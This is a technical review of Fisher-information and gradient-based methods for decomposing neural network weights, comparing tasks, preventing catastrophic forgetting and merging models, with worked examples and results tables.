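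The comparison with sparse autoencoders is less convincing because an autoencoder feature can be meaningful without matching one of the task's labels, which this test doesn't measure. The lead on question topics was also small, with 1.9% of NPEFF components sharing only a label, compared with 1.0% for the autoencoder.

With 512 components on the review task, NPEFF left about 40% of the squared size of each matrix unexplained on new examples. Adding components reduced the error, mostly by splitting broad components into narrower ones, so the number of directions depends partly on how much detail the researcher wants.

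### Changing the weights along a component

In the two-group example, moving the weights along a to affect the inputs that use a also disturbs the inputs that use b, because the two directions overlap. The curvature along a is 1 for the inputs that use a and 0.36 for those that use b. A step along (0.8, −0.6) avoids this because that direction is perpendicular to b. The curvature along it is 0 for the inputs that use b and 0.64 for those that use a.

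Matena and Raffel used the same idea. Before changing the weights along a component, they removed its overlap only with components more than 60 degrees away. This rule would have left the overlap between the directions a and b in place, since they are about 53 degrees apart. They then compared the average shift in the model's probabilities on the component's top 16 examples with the shift on random examples.

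| Method | Reviews | Topics | Requests | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| NPEFF, top answer only | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |

A ratio of 16.5 means that the top examples' probabilities moved 16.5 times as far as the others'. The top examples were no more sensitive to weight changes in general, so the effect is specific to the direction. Some selectivity is expected, because examples get high coefficients for being steep along the component. The experiment still shows that the predicted selectivity holds when the weights are actually changed, and that the sparse search recovers a usable direction in the weights. It doesn't identify the computation involved, as Matena and Raffel acknowledge.

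The components also contained information that the model's answers did not reflect. Without examples in the prompt, SmolLM2 classified only 63.8% of the reviews correctly. Matena and Raffel labelled components as positive or negative according to their top examples, added up each review's coefficients, and classified 88.7% correctly. A prompt with six well-chosen examples raised the model's own accuracy to 91.6%. Matena and Raffel conclude that much of the benefit of such prompts comes from helping the model adapt to the task's format. This is plausible, but their classifier's accuracy is partly due to the correct labels it could draw on, from up to 8,192 top examples.

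### Gradients between pairs of outputs

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of Fisher matrices. Their method, L3D, needs a gradient for each input, but the behavioural loss has none at the original weights. They therefore pick another input at random, hold its output y_r fixed as a reference, and compute

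∇D(f(x), y_r)

where D measures the difference between the two outputs. The gradient shows how to change the weights to move the output for x away from the reference.

L3D learns one matrix that turns each gradient into a list of coefficients, one per direction, and another that rebuilds the gradient from them. Before rebuilding the gradient, it keeps only the largest coefficients in each batch (10% of them in these experiments) and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error, so L3D must learn directions that let it rebuild any gradient from just a few of them. A direction can span several layers, but its part in each weight matrix must have low rank.

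The method uses only first derivatives. For a squared difference, the gradient is 2J(x)ᵀ(f(x) − y_r), where J(x) is again the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Averaging its outer product over many references gives

4 J(x)ᵀ M J(x), where M = average of (f(x) − y_r)(f(x) − y_r)ᵀ

The Fisher matrix for a classifier has the same form, with diag(π) − ππᵀ in place of 4M and J computed for the logits. Both matrices therefore describe how the weights affect the outputs, but they differ in how much each output counts. In L3D, outputs that vary across the dataset count more. If an output is the same for every input, L3D can't find a direction that changes only that output, even though the squared-difference behavioural loss is curved along that direction.

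Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on a network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The features overlap in the two-dimensional layer, but L3D found five weight directions, one for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. This is possible because each feature has its own weights into and out of the small layer, so the weight directions can be separate even when the activations overlap. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output, and a large enough step switched that output off.

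In the next experiment, the computations shared weights. A network with ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs learned to produce fixed mixtures of its inputs, so the weights into each output had to serve several inputs. L3D found ten directions, each mainly for one input, with an error of 6.4%. The mixing coefficients estimated from these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92).

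The hardest toy network had four hidden layers and squared each of its five inputs. L3D again found one direction per input, but the error rose to 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to keeping only 10% of the coefficients, which with five directions allows an average of half a direction per example. Steps along a direction mostly changed the intended output, though very large steps also began to change the others by much smaller amounts.

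For real models, they decomposed one block of a small language model trained on children's stories and one block of an image classifier, using 100 directions for each. In the language model, some directions had an obvious role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank" or "head" after "shook his". A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more understandable directions. The image classifier's error was 23%, compared with 40% for the language model, but many of its directions were harder to interpret and 40% were never used.

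L3D also doesn't show how much of the existing weights belongs to a direction. In the method from Braun and colleagues, the components must add up to the network's weights, so researchers can subtract a single component. L3D's directions only have to rebuild gradients, so they indicate which way to move the weights but not how far to move them to remove a computation.

### Rescaling gradients before decomposing them

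Steep directions can dominate a decomposition of gradients. Suppose typical gradients have a component of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. A 10% error in the large component then adds as much to the squared error as leaving out the small one, so a decomposition fitted to minimize squared error may not represent the small one.

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) corrects for this using EK-FAC, whose eigenvalues are the average squared gradients along each component of the curvature eigenbasis. Dividing a gradient's coefficient on each component by the square root of that component's eigenvalue gives every coefficient a typical size of about 1. In the example, the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so both coefficients become 1.

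Rosser applied the method to the language model Gemma-3 4B, which had been fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. The fine-tuning trained only 2.2 million added weights, in small matrices attached to the attention layers. For each training example, Rosser computed the gradient of the loss, kept its coefficients along the 50 steepest components of each of the 136 added modules, and rescaled them. Rosser then used a sparse decomposition to represent each gradient as a combination of a few of 500 shared directions, called atoms.

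Rosser judged each atom by the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 examples. Only five of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and they corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. The atoms seem to group examples by type of task rather than subject. But 457 scored below 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the 500 as noise or overly broad mixtures.

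The projection keeps only the fifty highest-curvature components, about 0.3% of those in an average module, and rescaling can't restore the rest. If rare facts depend on low-curvature directions, as the experiments on OLMo-2 suggest, this version of the method would probably miss those directions.

Rosser then changed the model's weights by adding or subtracting five of the atoms, and counted how often the target behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions. The table gives the highest and lowest percentages across five step sizes in both directions.

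| Behaviour | Coherence of atom | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with yes, no, true or false | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Writing code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing information | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The atoms evidently affect behaviour, but the similarity of the gradients didn't predict how strongly. Drops in the number of lists or yes-or-no answers are harder to interpret than increases, because a damaged model also stops producing them. The model did lose coherence at large steps along the yes-or-no atom.

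The increase in bulleted lists extended well beyond the questions that invited them. About 60 of the 100 questions invited bullets, and the other 40 or so were neutral. If 94 answers contained bullets, at least about 34 of those were answers to neutral questions.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest reversing the order. Researchers could first split a model's weights into interpretable components, then express new gradients in terms of those components to see what the model learns from each training step.

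### Assumptions, cost and selectivity

| Method | Main assumptions | Cost | Effect on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | Examples share a limited set of directions, each involving few weights | About 100 hours on one graphics processor for 100,000 topic questions | Top examples changed 12 to 45 times as much as random ones |
| L3D | A few low-rank directions can rebuild each gradient, and local slopes predict larger changes | One gradient per pair of outputs; tried on one block of each real model | Small in toy models |
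| Gradient Atoms | The steepest components contain the shared structure, and each example uses few atoms | About 25 minutes, plus the EK-FAC calculation | Large for bulleted lists; neutral questions not scored separately |

The running times are not directly comparable. Gradient Atoms was quick partly because it analysed only 2.2 million weights and 5,000 examples. Nearly all of NPEFF's time went on computing the Fisher matrices, which researchers can do in parallel. Using only the top answer's gradient would cut the 100 hours to about 12, while the sparse autoencoder took about two hours.

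NPEFF provides the best evidence of selectivity in a real language model, but only for inputs from the task used to find the components. None of these tests shows that a direction is the only one that could affect the chosen inputs. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) reports that, during training on several tasks at once, directions computed from a network's combined weight updates were no more informative than random ones, whereas directions computed from each task's gradients were closely linked to the features being learned. Even the directions from each task's gradients were not the only ones with a causal effect.

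All three methods also depend on derivatives at a single set of weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample many nearby sets of weights that keep the overall loss low, and measure whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together. If each input's loss were linear over this region and the total loss quadratic, with its minimum at the trained weights, the covariance would be

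gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

where g and g′ are the two inputs' gradients, H is the Hessian of the total loss, and β and γ control how far the samples spread. This is a similarity between gradients rescaled by curvature, much like the one behind Gradient Atoms. Sampling can also capture effects that the approximation misses.

Adam and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. Losses on inputs from different tasks had almost no covariance, and the inputs formed separate clusters for addition and division. In an image classifier, the groupings broadly followed a dictionary's hierarchy of categories. For example, dogs were near other mammals. The method finds inputs that depend on the same weights, but it doesn't produce a direction in which to change those weights.

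## Measuring which weights different tasks share

Researchers can also compare whole tasks instead of individual inputs. They compute a Fisher matrix for each task, usually keep only its diagonal, which has one score per weight, and compare the scores across tasks. If a weight has a high score for two tasks, a small change to it would affect the network's answers in both. Researchers have used these scores to choose which trained network to start from for a new task, and to protect a network's old abilities while it learns new ones.

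### Turning a task into a vector

*TASK2VEC* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) represents a task as a vector, called a task embedding, of how much Fisher information each part of a network carries about the task. The procedure for image classification is as follows.

1. Take a "probe network" that has already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Achille and colleagues mostly used ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier.
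2. Replace its output layer and train the new one on the task's labels, keeping all the other weights fixed.
3. Estimate the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for those other weights.
4. Average the scores within each filter, a small group of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. The list of averages is the embedding.

A network with one hidden layer shows why the output layer needs retraining. Suppose hidden neuron k has a sigmoid output z_k, between 0 and 1, which the output layer multiplies by v_k to help compute the probability p of "yes". The gradient of the loss for the weight from input x_j to this neuron is

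(p − y) v_k z_k (1 − z_k) x_j

where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the new output layer ignores neuron k, v_k is zero, and so is the Fisher score of every weight into that neuron. The output layer therefore carries information about the task's labels into the embedding, even though the Fisher matrix draws its own labels from the model. The factor p − y means that uncertain examples count most. Harder tasks should then have longer embeddings, and Achille and colleagues found that length did correlate with test error.

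They estimate the diagonal by adding random noise to the weights and learning how much noise each can tolerate. For one weight with curvature h, noise with variance s raises the expected loss by about ½hs. (The slope contributes nothing on average, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative.) The best choice would be no noise at all, so they add a penalty for departing from a fixed, wide distribution:

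½hs + ½β(cs − log s)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and 1/c is the variance of the wide distribution. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

1/s = h/β + c

(The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2 in front of h, which doesn't affect the argument.) With β = 0.1 and c = 1, a weight with a curvature of 5 gets a score of 51, and a weight with no curvature gets 1. When there are few examples, the scores stay close to c instead of fluctuating wildly. Adding noise also measures the loss over a neighbourhood, so a small irregularity at the exact trained weights has less influence. But this procedure uses the task's own loss, so it estimates the Hessian. The estimate matches the Fisher matrix only if the remainder term is small, which it may not be, because the probe's inner weights weren't trained on the task.

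All tasks must be scored on the same probe network because the scores have no meaning outside it. Suppose two networks are identical except that their two hidden neurons are swapped. They compute the same function, but the same task could have scores of (100, 4) in the first and (4, 100) in the second. The cosine similarity between these vectors is only 0.08.

### Comparing two embeddings

Some filters have much larger scores than others on every task, and they can hide the differences elsewhere. Achille and colleagues therefore divide each entry by the sum of the two tasks' entries before computing the cosine distance:

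d(F_a, F_b) = 1 − cos(F_a / (F_a + F_b), F_b / (F_a + F_b))

The example below has three entries.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Task B | 90 | 1 | 4 |
| Task A after division | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Task B after division | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The raw vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999 because the first entry outweighs the others. After the division, the similarity is about 0.61, so the distance is 0.39.

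The division would turn entries of 0.0004 and 0.0001 into 0.80 and 0.20, just as it would 4 and 1, so random errors in tiny scores could affect the result as much as real differences in large ones. The constant c in the noise-based estimate limits this problem by adding the same amount to every entry. Even after the division, the distance depends somewhat on the overall size of the scores. If we multiply all of task B's scores by ten, the similarity rises from 0.61 to 0.69.

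### Species, clothes and choosing a network

Achille and colleagues embedded 1,460 tasks. In 232 of them, the network had to tell apart species within a group, such as rodents, and the rest concerned attributes of clothes. Distances between the species tasks broadly followed biological classification, and bird tasks from two separate datasets ended up close together. Achille and colleagues show this match in plots but don't report a correlation coefficient. They didn't expect a perfect match, because closely related species may need very different features to tell them apart.

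A simpler embedding, the probe's average activations on the task's images, also separated the groups of species, so the clothing tasks are a better test of whether the Fisher scores add information. The clothing tasks share the same images and differ only in their labels, so the average activations put them all in one uninformative cluster. The Fisher embeddings placed the tasks of recognising jeans, denim and ripped clothing near one another.

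The practical test was to choose a feature extractor, a trained network whose activations serve as the inputs to a new classifier. The candidates were "experts", copies of ResNet-34 trained further on a particular task or group of tasks. Achille and colleagues trained classifiers on top of the experts to find the best one for each new task. The table shows the relative increase in error over the best expert when they chose by a method that needed less computation. The best expert's average error was 31.2% on the species tasks and 22.9% on the mixed ones.

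| How they chose | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +59.5% | +112.5% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | +30.2% | +75.7% |
| Expert from the nearest task | +42.5% | +40.3% |
| Nearest task, adjusted for complexity | +10.0% | +29.2% |
| Adjusted distance plus a learned correction | +6.8% | +27.8% |

On the species tasks, choosing the expert from the nearest task worked worse than always using the general network. The method worked well only after an adjustment that favours complex source tasks. It takes the distance between the two tasks and subtracts 0.15 times the source task's distance from the "trivial" embedding, in which every entry equals c. A network trained on a very similar but simple task may not have learned enough to be useful, so the similarity of two tasks' scores does not measure how much one helps with the other.

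### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns task A and then task B usually loses its ability at A, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used the Fisher diagonal to reduce it. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on task B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

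where θ* holds the weights after task A, F_i is the Fisher score of weight i on task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the data for the two tasks are independent, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. The middle term contains all the information about task A, but it is too complicated to compute. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with the logarithm of a normal distribution centred on θ*, in which the weights are independent and weight i has a variance of 1/F_i. That logarithm is minus the penalty with λ = 1, plus a constant. This penalty is the quadratic approximation of the loss on task A without the interactions between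 weights.

They first tested EWC on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and created each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random order. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell steeply as soon as the network started on the second. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. EWC learned a long series of such tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

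The harder test used sets of ten Atari games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game so that 1 meant human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several, though it didn't match ten separate networks. Each game also had a small number of its own weights, which helped.

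### Fisher overlap, layer by layer

EWC might work by giving each task its own weights, or it might let tasks share them. To find out, Kirkpatrick and colleagues scaled each task's Fisher matrix so that its diagonal summed to 1, and defined the overlap as

overlap = 1 − ½ tr(F₁ + F₂ − 2(F₁F₂)^½)

An overlap of 1 means the matrices are proportional, and 0 means the tasks depend on entirely different weights. For diagonal matrices, the formula reduces to the sum of √(f_i g_i), where f_i and g_i are the scaled scores of weight i.

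In a network with six hidden layers, the Fisher overlap between two tasks was high in every layer when the tasks differed only in the order of the pixels in an 8 × 8 block in the middle of the image. When the shuffled block covered 26 × 26 pixels, almost the whole image, the overlap was low in the early layers but still high near the output. This makes sense because the inputs looked completely different but the ten possible answers were the same. The overlap in the first layer was probably also low because shuffling moves the pixels that are always black, and weights from those pixels have a Fisher score of zero.

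How much two tasks appear to share depends as much on the measure as on the layer. For the scores (100, 4, 1) and (90, 1, 4), the Fisher overlap is 0.99, but the similarity after Achille and colleagues' division is 0.61. The overlap depends mostly on the weights with the highest scores, while the divided version counts all entries equally. A claim that two tasks "share 99% of their weights" could therefore be true under the Fisher overlap but badly misleading under the divided version.

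### What the diagonal leaves out

In the two-weight network from the start of this report, a diagonal penalty would be 2.5 for a step of length one in any direction, although the loss actually rises by 4.5 along the steep direction and 0.5 along the shallow one. EWC would therefore allow too much movement along the steep direction and too little along the shallow one. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also criticizes the Fisher diagonal in general for discarding the correlations between weights. CrispEdit's K-FAC matrices, described earlier, keep some of those correlations within each layer.

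Kirkpatrick and colleagues found another weakness in their own method. They trained a network on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that was larger on weights with low Fisher scores did less harm than equal noise on every weight, so the scores were informative. But noise confined to weights that supposedly had no effect on the output did as much harm as the noise shaped by the scores, when it should have done none. They concluded that the method was too confident that some weights were unimportant, and attributed this to its use of curvature at a single point. Another possible cause is that they estimated each Fisher diagonal from only 100 small batches of play, which could have missed situations in which those weights mattered.

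EWC's benefit also depends on whether the network is given the task at test time. Li and colleagues tested EWC on MNIST with the digits split into five pairs, learned one after another. When the network was given the pair each image came from, EWC raised accuracy from 95.9% to 99.6%. When it had to classify among all ten digits, accuracy was 19.2% with EWC and 19.9% without, about what a network would score if it classified only the last pair correctly. These results don't show that EWC's diagonal approximation caused the low accuracy, because training never required the network to distinguish digits from different pairs.

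### Task embeddings for text

In *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) adapted Task2Vec to 33 language tasks of three kinds: classifying texts, answering questions, and labelling each word in a sentence, for example with its part of speech. They trained BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, on one task and then on another, and measured how much the first helped with the second. They did this for over 3,000 combinations of tasks and amounts of data.

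One study computed the diagonal of the empirical Fisher on each task, for both the weights and the activations of several parts of the model. For each part, it ranked the candidate source tasks by the plain cosine similarity between their diagonals and the target task's, then merged the rankings.

They also broke the rule of keeping the probe fixed by fine-tuning all of BERT on each task before computing that task's scores. This predicted transfer better when data were scarce, though they leave the reason open. The scores can still be compared across tasks because every copy started from the same BERT, so the weights should mostly have kept their roles.

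The table shows the rank each method gave the best of 32 source tasks when the target task had only 1,000 training examples. Lower is better, and random guessing would average 16.5.

| Target tasks | Size of source dataset | Average activations | Fisher embedding | Activations and Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Answering questions | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
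| Labelling words | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

For question-answering tasks, the Fisher embedding was hardly better than average activations, which describe only the text. It was much better for word-labelling tasks, many of which use the same text with different labels, just as the clothing tasks used the same images. The Fisher embedding also placed two part-of-speech tasks close together although their texts came from different sources.

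Both embeddings failed to predict some surprising results. For example, when data were scarce, the question-answering task DROP gained most from training on word-labelling tasks.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 22 of the tasks, comparing the empirical Fisher with Adam's running average of squared gradients. They report the average rank of the best source task and its mean reciprocal rank, where first place counts as 1, second as ½, and so on. Computing the Fisher scores took about 14 hours in total.

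| Candidates | Measure | Fisher | Adam's average | Dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, 10 sources | Average rank | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Text classification, 10 sources | Reciprocal rank | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Text classification, 21 sources | Average rank | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Text classification, 21 sources | Reciprocal rank | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Question answering, 10 sources | Average rank | 5.3 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
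| Question answering, 10 sources | Reciprocal rank | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Question answering, 21 sources | Average rank | 8.0 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Question answering, 21 sources | Reciprocal rank | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Adam's average gave a better average rank every time, but with 21 sources the Fisher did better on reciprocal rank. Adam's average takes less compute and therefore seems to be about as good a choice. More worryingly, the Fisher barely beat guessing on average rank for question answering, reaching 5.3 when guessing among ten sources gives 5.5. Its reciprocal rank of 0.46 is better than the 0.29 expected from guessing, so it often ranked the best source near the top but sometimes placed it near the bottom. Li and colleagues warn that many sources help about equally, which makes any ranking noisy.

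In *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, Sileo and Moens (2021) trained one model on 101 language tasks and gave it a vector indicating which task it was doing. Accuracy averaged 67.5% with Fisher vectors, 69.9% with average text activations and 79.7% with vectors learned during training. These results are only weak evidence against weight-based embeddings, because the Fisher vectors described a single set of activations rather than the weights.

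A distance between tasks also needs a baseline, such as the distance between two samples from the same dataset. In *Beyond Scale*, Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023) embedded batches of text with GPT-2 as a fixed probe, retraining only its final layer. The average distance was 0.24 between two batches from the web-text dataset C4, 0.21 between two from WikiText-103, and 0.27 between one batch from each. Most of the 0.27 would have been there if both batches had come from the same dataset.

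### Skills and languages in large language models

Evidence from larger models is more scattered, and much of it comes from scores other than the Fisher diagonal. *Less is MoE* selects a fixed number of a language model's most important internal dimensions for each of eight benchmarks and reports how many each pair of benchmarks shares.

| Benchmarks | Shared dimensions |
|---|---|
| C-Eval and CMMLU (both Chinese academic tests) | 69.6% |
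| HumanEval and MBPP (both programming) | 66.5% |
| GSM8K and MATH (both mathematics) | 65.3% |
| MMLU and CMMLU (English and Chinese academic tests) | 57.6% |
| MBPP and CMMLU (programming and Chinese tests) | 53.6% |

Two Chinese tests share more dimensions than a Chinese test and its English counterpart, which suggests that language matters as well as the type of question. The differences between pairs are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many dimensions each benchmark keeps. If each kept a random half, any two would share about 50%, and if each kept a random 60%, they would share about 60%.

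*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) shows how much a baseline can change the result. It compares Fisher eigenvectors for the outputs of different models, not for the weights behind different tasks. Most of the raw overlap came from the models giving similar probabilities to the same words. To measure the rest, the study subtracts the overlap that remains when the directions are random but the size of each word's shift stays the same.

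Tasks also share unimportant weights. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that deleting the weights with the lowest Fisher scores on one task consistently had little effect on accuracy on the other tasks. These shared weights can distort a comparison between tasks. If a weight has the same tiny score for two tasks, Achille and colleagues' division turns both scores into 0.5, so thousands of such weights would make almost any two tasks look similar. The Fisher overlap mostly avoids this problem because these weights add almost nothing to it.

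### The same weights in different directions

Two tasks can depend equally on the same weights and still not interfere with each other. Take a network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every input in task A is (1, 1) and every input in task B is (1, −1). With half the squared error as the loss, their Fisher matrices are

```
F_A = | 1  1 |      F_B = |  1  −1 |
      | 1  1 |            | −1   1 |
```

Both diagonals are (1, 1), so the diagonal overlap is 1, the highest possible. But F_A multiplied by F_B is zero, so the overlap between the full matrices is 0. Moving the weights along (1, −1) changes the output for task B but not for task A.

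Deleting single weights would not reveal that the tasks are separable. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the outputs are 3 for task A and 1 for task B. Deleting w₁ lowers both outputs by 2, so the tasks appear to share it. Removing the weights' component along (1, 1) instead lowers task A's output to zero without changing task B's.

*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on whether this happens in practice. Across 15 tasks, most of the weights that several tasks used had gradients of the same sign on all of those tasks, and only a small fraction had both signs. The paper interprets this as tasks reusing the same basic abilities. The result suggests that tasks often pull individual weights the same way, which a Fisher diagonal can't show because it squares the gradients. But tasks could agree for a shallower reason, such as a shared answer format. The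 signs also don't show how weights act together. In the two-weight example, both tasks could pull w₁ upwards while pulling w₂ in opposite directions.

### What an ablation check would look like

Fisher overlap can show that small changes to certain weights would affect both tasks. To test whether the tasks rely on those weights, researchers would have to remove them. They could score weights by F_i w_i², as in optimal brain damage, and then ablate equal numbers of weights from several groups. If the scores are right, the losses on new examples should change roughly as follows.

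| Weights removed | Task A | Task B | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores on A only | Large rise | Little change | Little change |
| High scores on B only | Little change | Large rise | Little change |
| High scores on both | Large rise | Large rise | Little change |
| Random, with matching layers and sizes | Little change | Little change | Little change |

If removing the shared weights damages the unrelated task just as badly, they probably support something every task needs, such as producing grammatical text.

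Researchers should also test both orders, starting from task A's weights and from task B's. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) did this for language models that use the same facts in different tasks, by training a separate mask for each ordered pair of tasks. Removing the facts as one task encoded them damaged some of the other tasks but not all, and task format strongly predicted which. Tasks in which the model discriminates between answers were more entangled than tasks in which it generates one. This is direct evidence that tasks which need the same knowledge can depend on different weights.

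The check would need a second round to detect tasks that use the same weights in different directions. Researchers would use each task's K-FAC matrices, or its exact Fisher matrix in a small network, to find and remove directions that are steep for task A and flat for task B. If only performance on task A drops, the tasks are separable even though they share weights.

Two tasks may not share a mechanism even if deleting the same weights harms both. The model might use those weights to recognise numbers in one task and dates in the other. A stronger test would predict the errors that a specific change to the computation will cause. For example, if a model uses the same procedure to carry in addition and to borrow in subtraction, an edit that stops it from carrying should also stop it from borrowing, while its other answers stay correct.

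## Testing Fisher scores by merging, training and erasing weights

Researchers use Fisher scores to merge models, to choose which weights to train, and to make a network forget part of its training data. These uses also test the scores, because if the scores identify the weights that a task depends on, they should work better than simpler rules, such as plain averaging or choosing weights by size or at random.

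### Merging models with a weighted average

Fine-tuning one starting model on different tasks gives several models with different skills, and merging tries to combine them without further training. The simplest method averages each weight across the models. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, let each model count in proportion to its Fisher score for that weight:

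θ = Σ_m λ_m F_m θ_m / Σ_m λ_m F_m

Here θ_m is the weight's value in model m, F_m is its Fisher score there, and λ_m sets how much the model counts overall. The merged value minimises the sum over models of ½ λ_m F_m (θ − θ_m)², the same quadratic penalty that elastic weight consolidation uses.

Suppose a weight has a value of 1 and a Fisher score of 9 in model A, and a value of 3 and a Fisher score of 1 in model B. If the models count equally, the Fisher-weighted average is (9 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 1.2.

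| Merged weight | Predicted rise in A's loss | Predicted rise in B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (plain average) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1.2 (Fisher average) | 0.18 | 1.62 | 1.8 |

The total loss is lower, but task B does worse than with plain averaging. The prediction also holds only if each loss stays quadratic as far as the merged weights, so Matena and Raffel merge only models that started from the same weights.

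For each of three tasks, they first merged five copies of BERT that other people had fine-tuned on that task. Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three and did about as well as running all five models and averaging their predictions. The advantage was less clear when they merged a model fine-tuned to classify scientific text with one trained further on text from the same field. The scores below are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

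| Method | ChemProt | ACL-ARC | SciERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 70.5 ± 3.2 | 81.0 ± 0.4 |
| Plain average | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 81.7 ± 0.5 |
| Fisher average | 83.1 ± 0.4 | 73.2 ± 1.7 | 81.3 ± 0.5 |

The two kinds of average differ by less than one standard deviation on every dataset.

When Li and colleagues merged eight language models, Fisher merging beat plain averaging overall but did worse on three of the eight datasets. On ROPES, a reading-comprehension dataset, it scored 12.6, against 45.1 for plain averaging. One possible cause is the overall size of the Fisher scores. If one model's Fisher scores are all ten times larger than a second model's, every merged weight lies ten elevenths of the way from the second model's value to the first's, regardless of which weights score highest within each model. The factors λ_m can correct this, but Li and colleagues'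 formula left them out.

### Fisher merging in larger language models

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared eight merging methods on Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights in *MergeBench*. They fine-tuned copies of each model on mathematics, coding, safety, instruction following or multilingual tasks, and measured how much of each fine-tuned copy's performance the merged model kept. Fisher merging did relatively badly in most settings. One of the best methods, a version of Localize-and-Stitch, keeps the largest weight changes that fine-tuning made and uses no gradients to choose them.

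Magnitude beat Fisher scores here, but other differences between the methods may have contributed. They combine the chosen weights differently, and He and colleagues tuned the share of weights that Localize-and-Stitch kept, whereas their Fisher formula had no λ_m to tune. Magnitude isn't reliable either. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), TIES, which also discards small changes, stayed close to the original model's performance, while task arithmetic, which adds up all the changes and multiplies them by one constant, improved steadily as more models were merged.

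He and colleagues suspect that using only the diagonal of the matrix hurts Fisher merging. The two tasks from the previous section, whose inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), show how this can happen. Suppose model A has weights (3, 0) and outputs 3 on its input, and model B has weights (1, 0) and outputs 1 on its own. The diagonals are equal, so Fisher merging simply averages the weights to (2, 0), which outputs 2 on both tasks. Merging with the full matrices gives (2, 1), which outputs 3 on task A and 1 on task B, as the separate models did.

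RegMean, which weights each layer by the correlations between its inputs, would also find (2, 1). It was competitive on He and colleagues' smaller models but lost its advantage on the larger ones, so restoring some of the interactions does not always help.

Measuring curvature more accurately doesn't guarantee a better merge. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) found that the empirical Fisher worked better for merging than the true Fisher, even though only the true Fisher measures the curvature of the output probabilities.

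According to *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025), developers of large models still mostly merge by averaging. Convenience is part of the reason. Li and colleagues note that the popular library mergekit doesn't offer Fisher merging because it doesn't support methods that need gradients or outside data.

### Training half a per cent of the weights

Fisher scores can also decide which weights to train. In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) compute the Fisher diagonal for the new task before training, then train only the k weights with the highest scores, a set they call a FISH mask. Elastic weight consolidation instead holds high-scoring weights in place, because its scores come from an old task.

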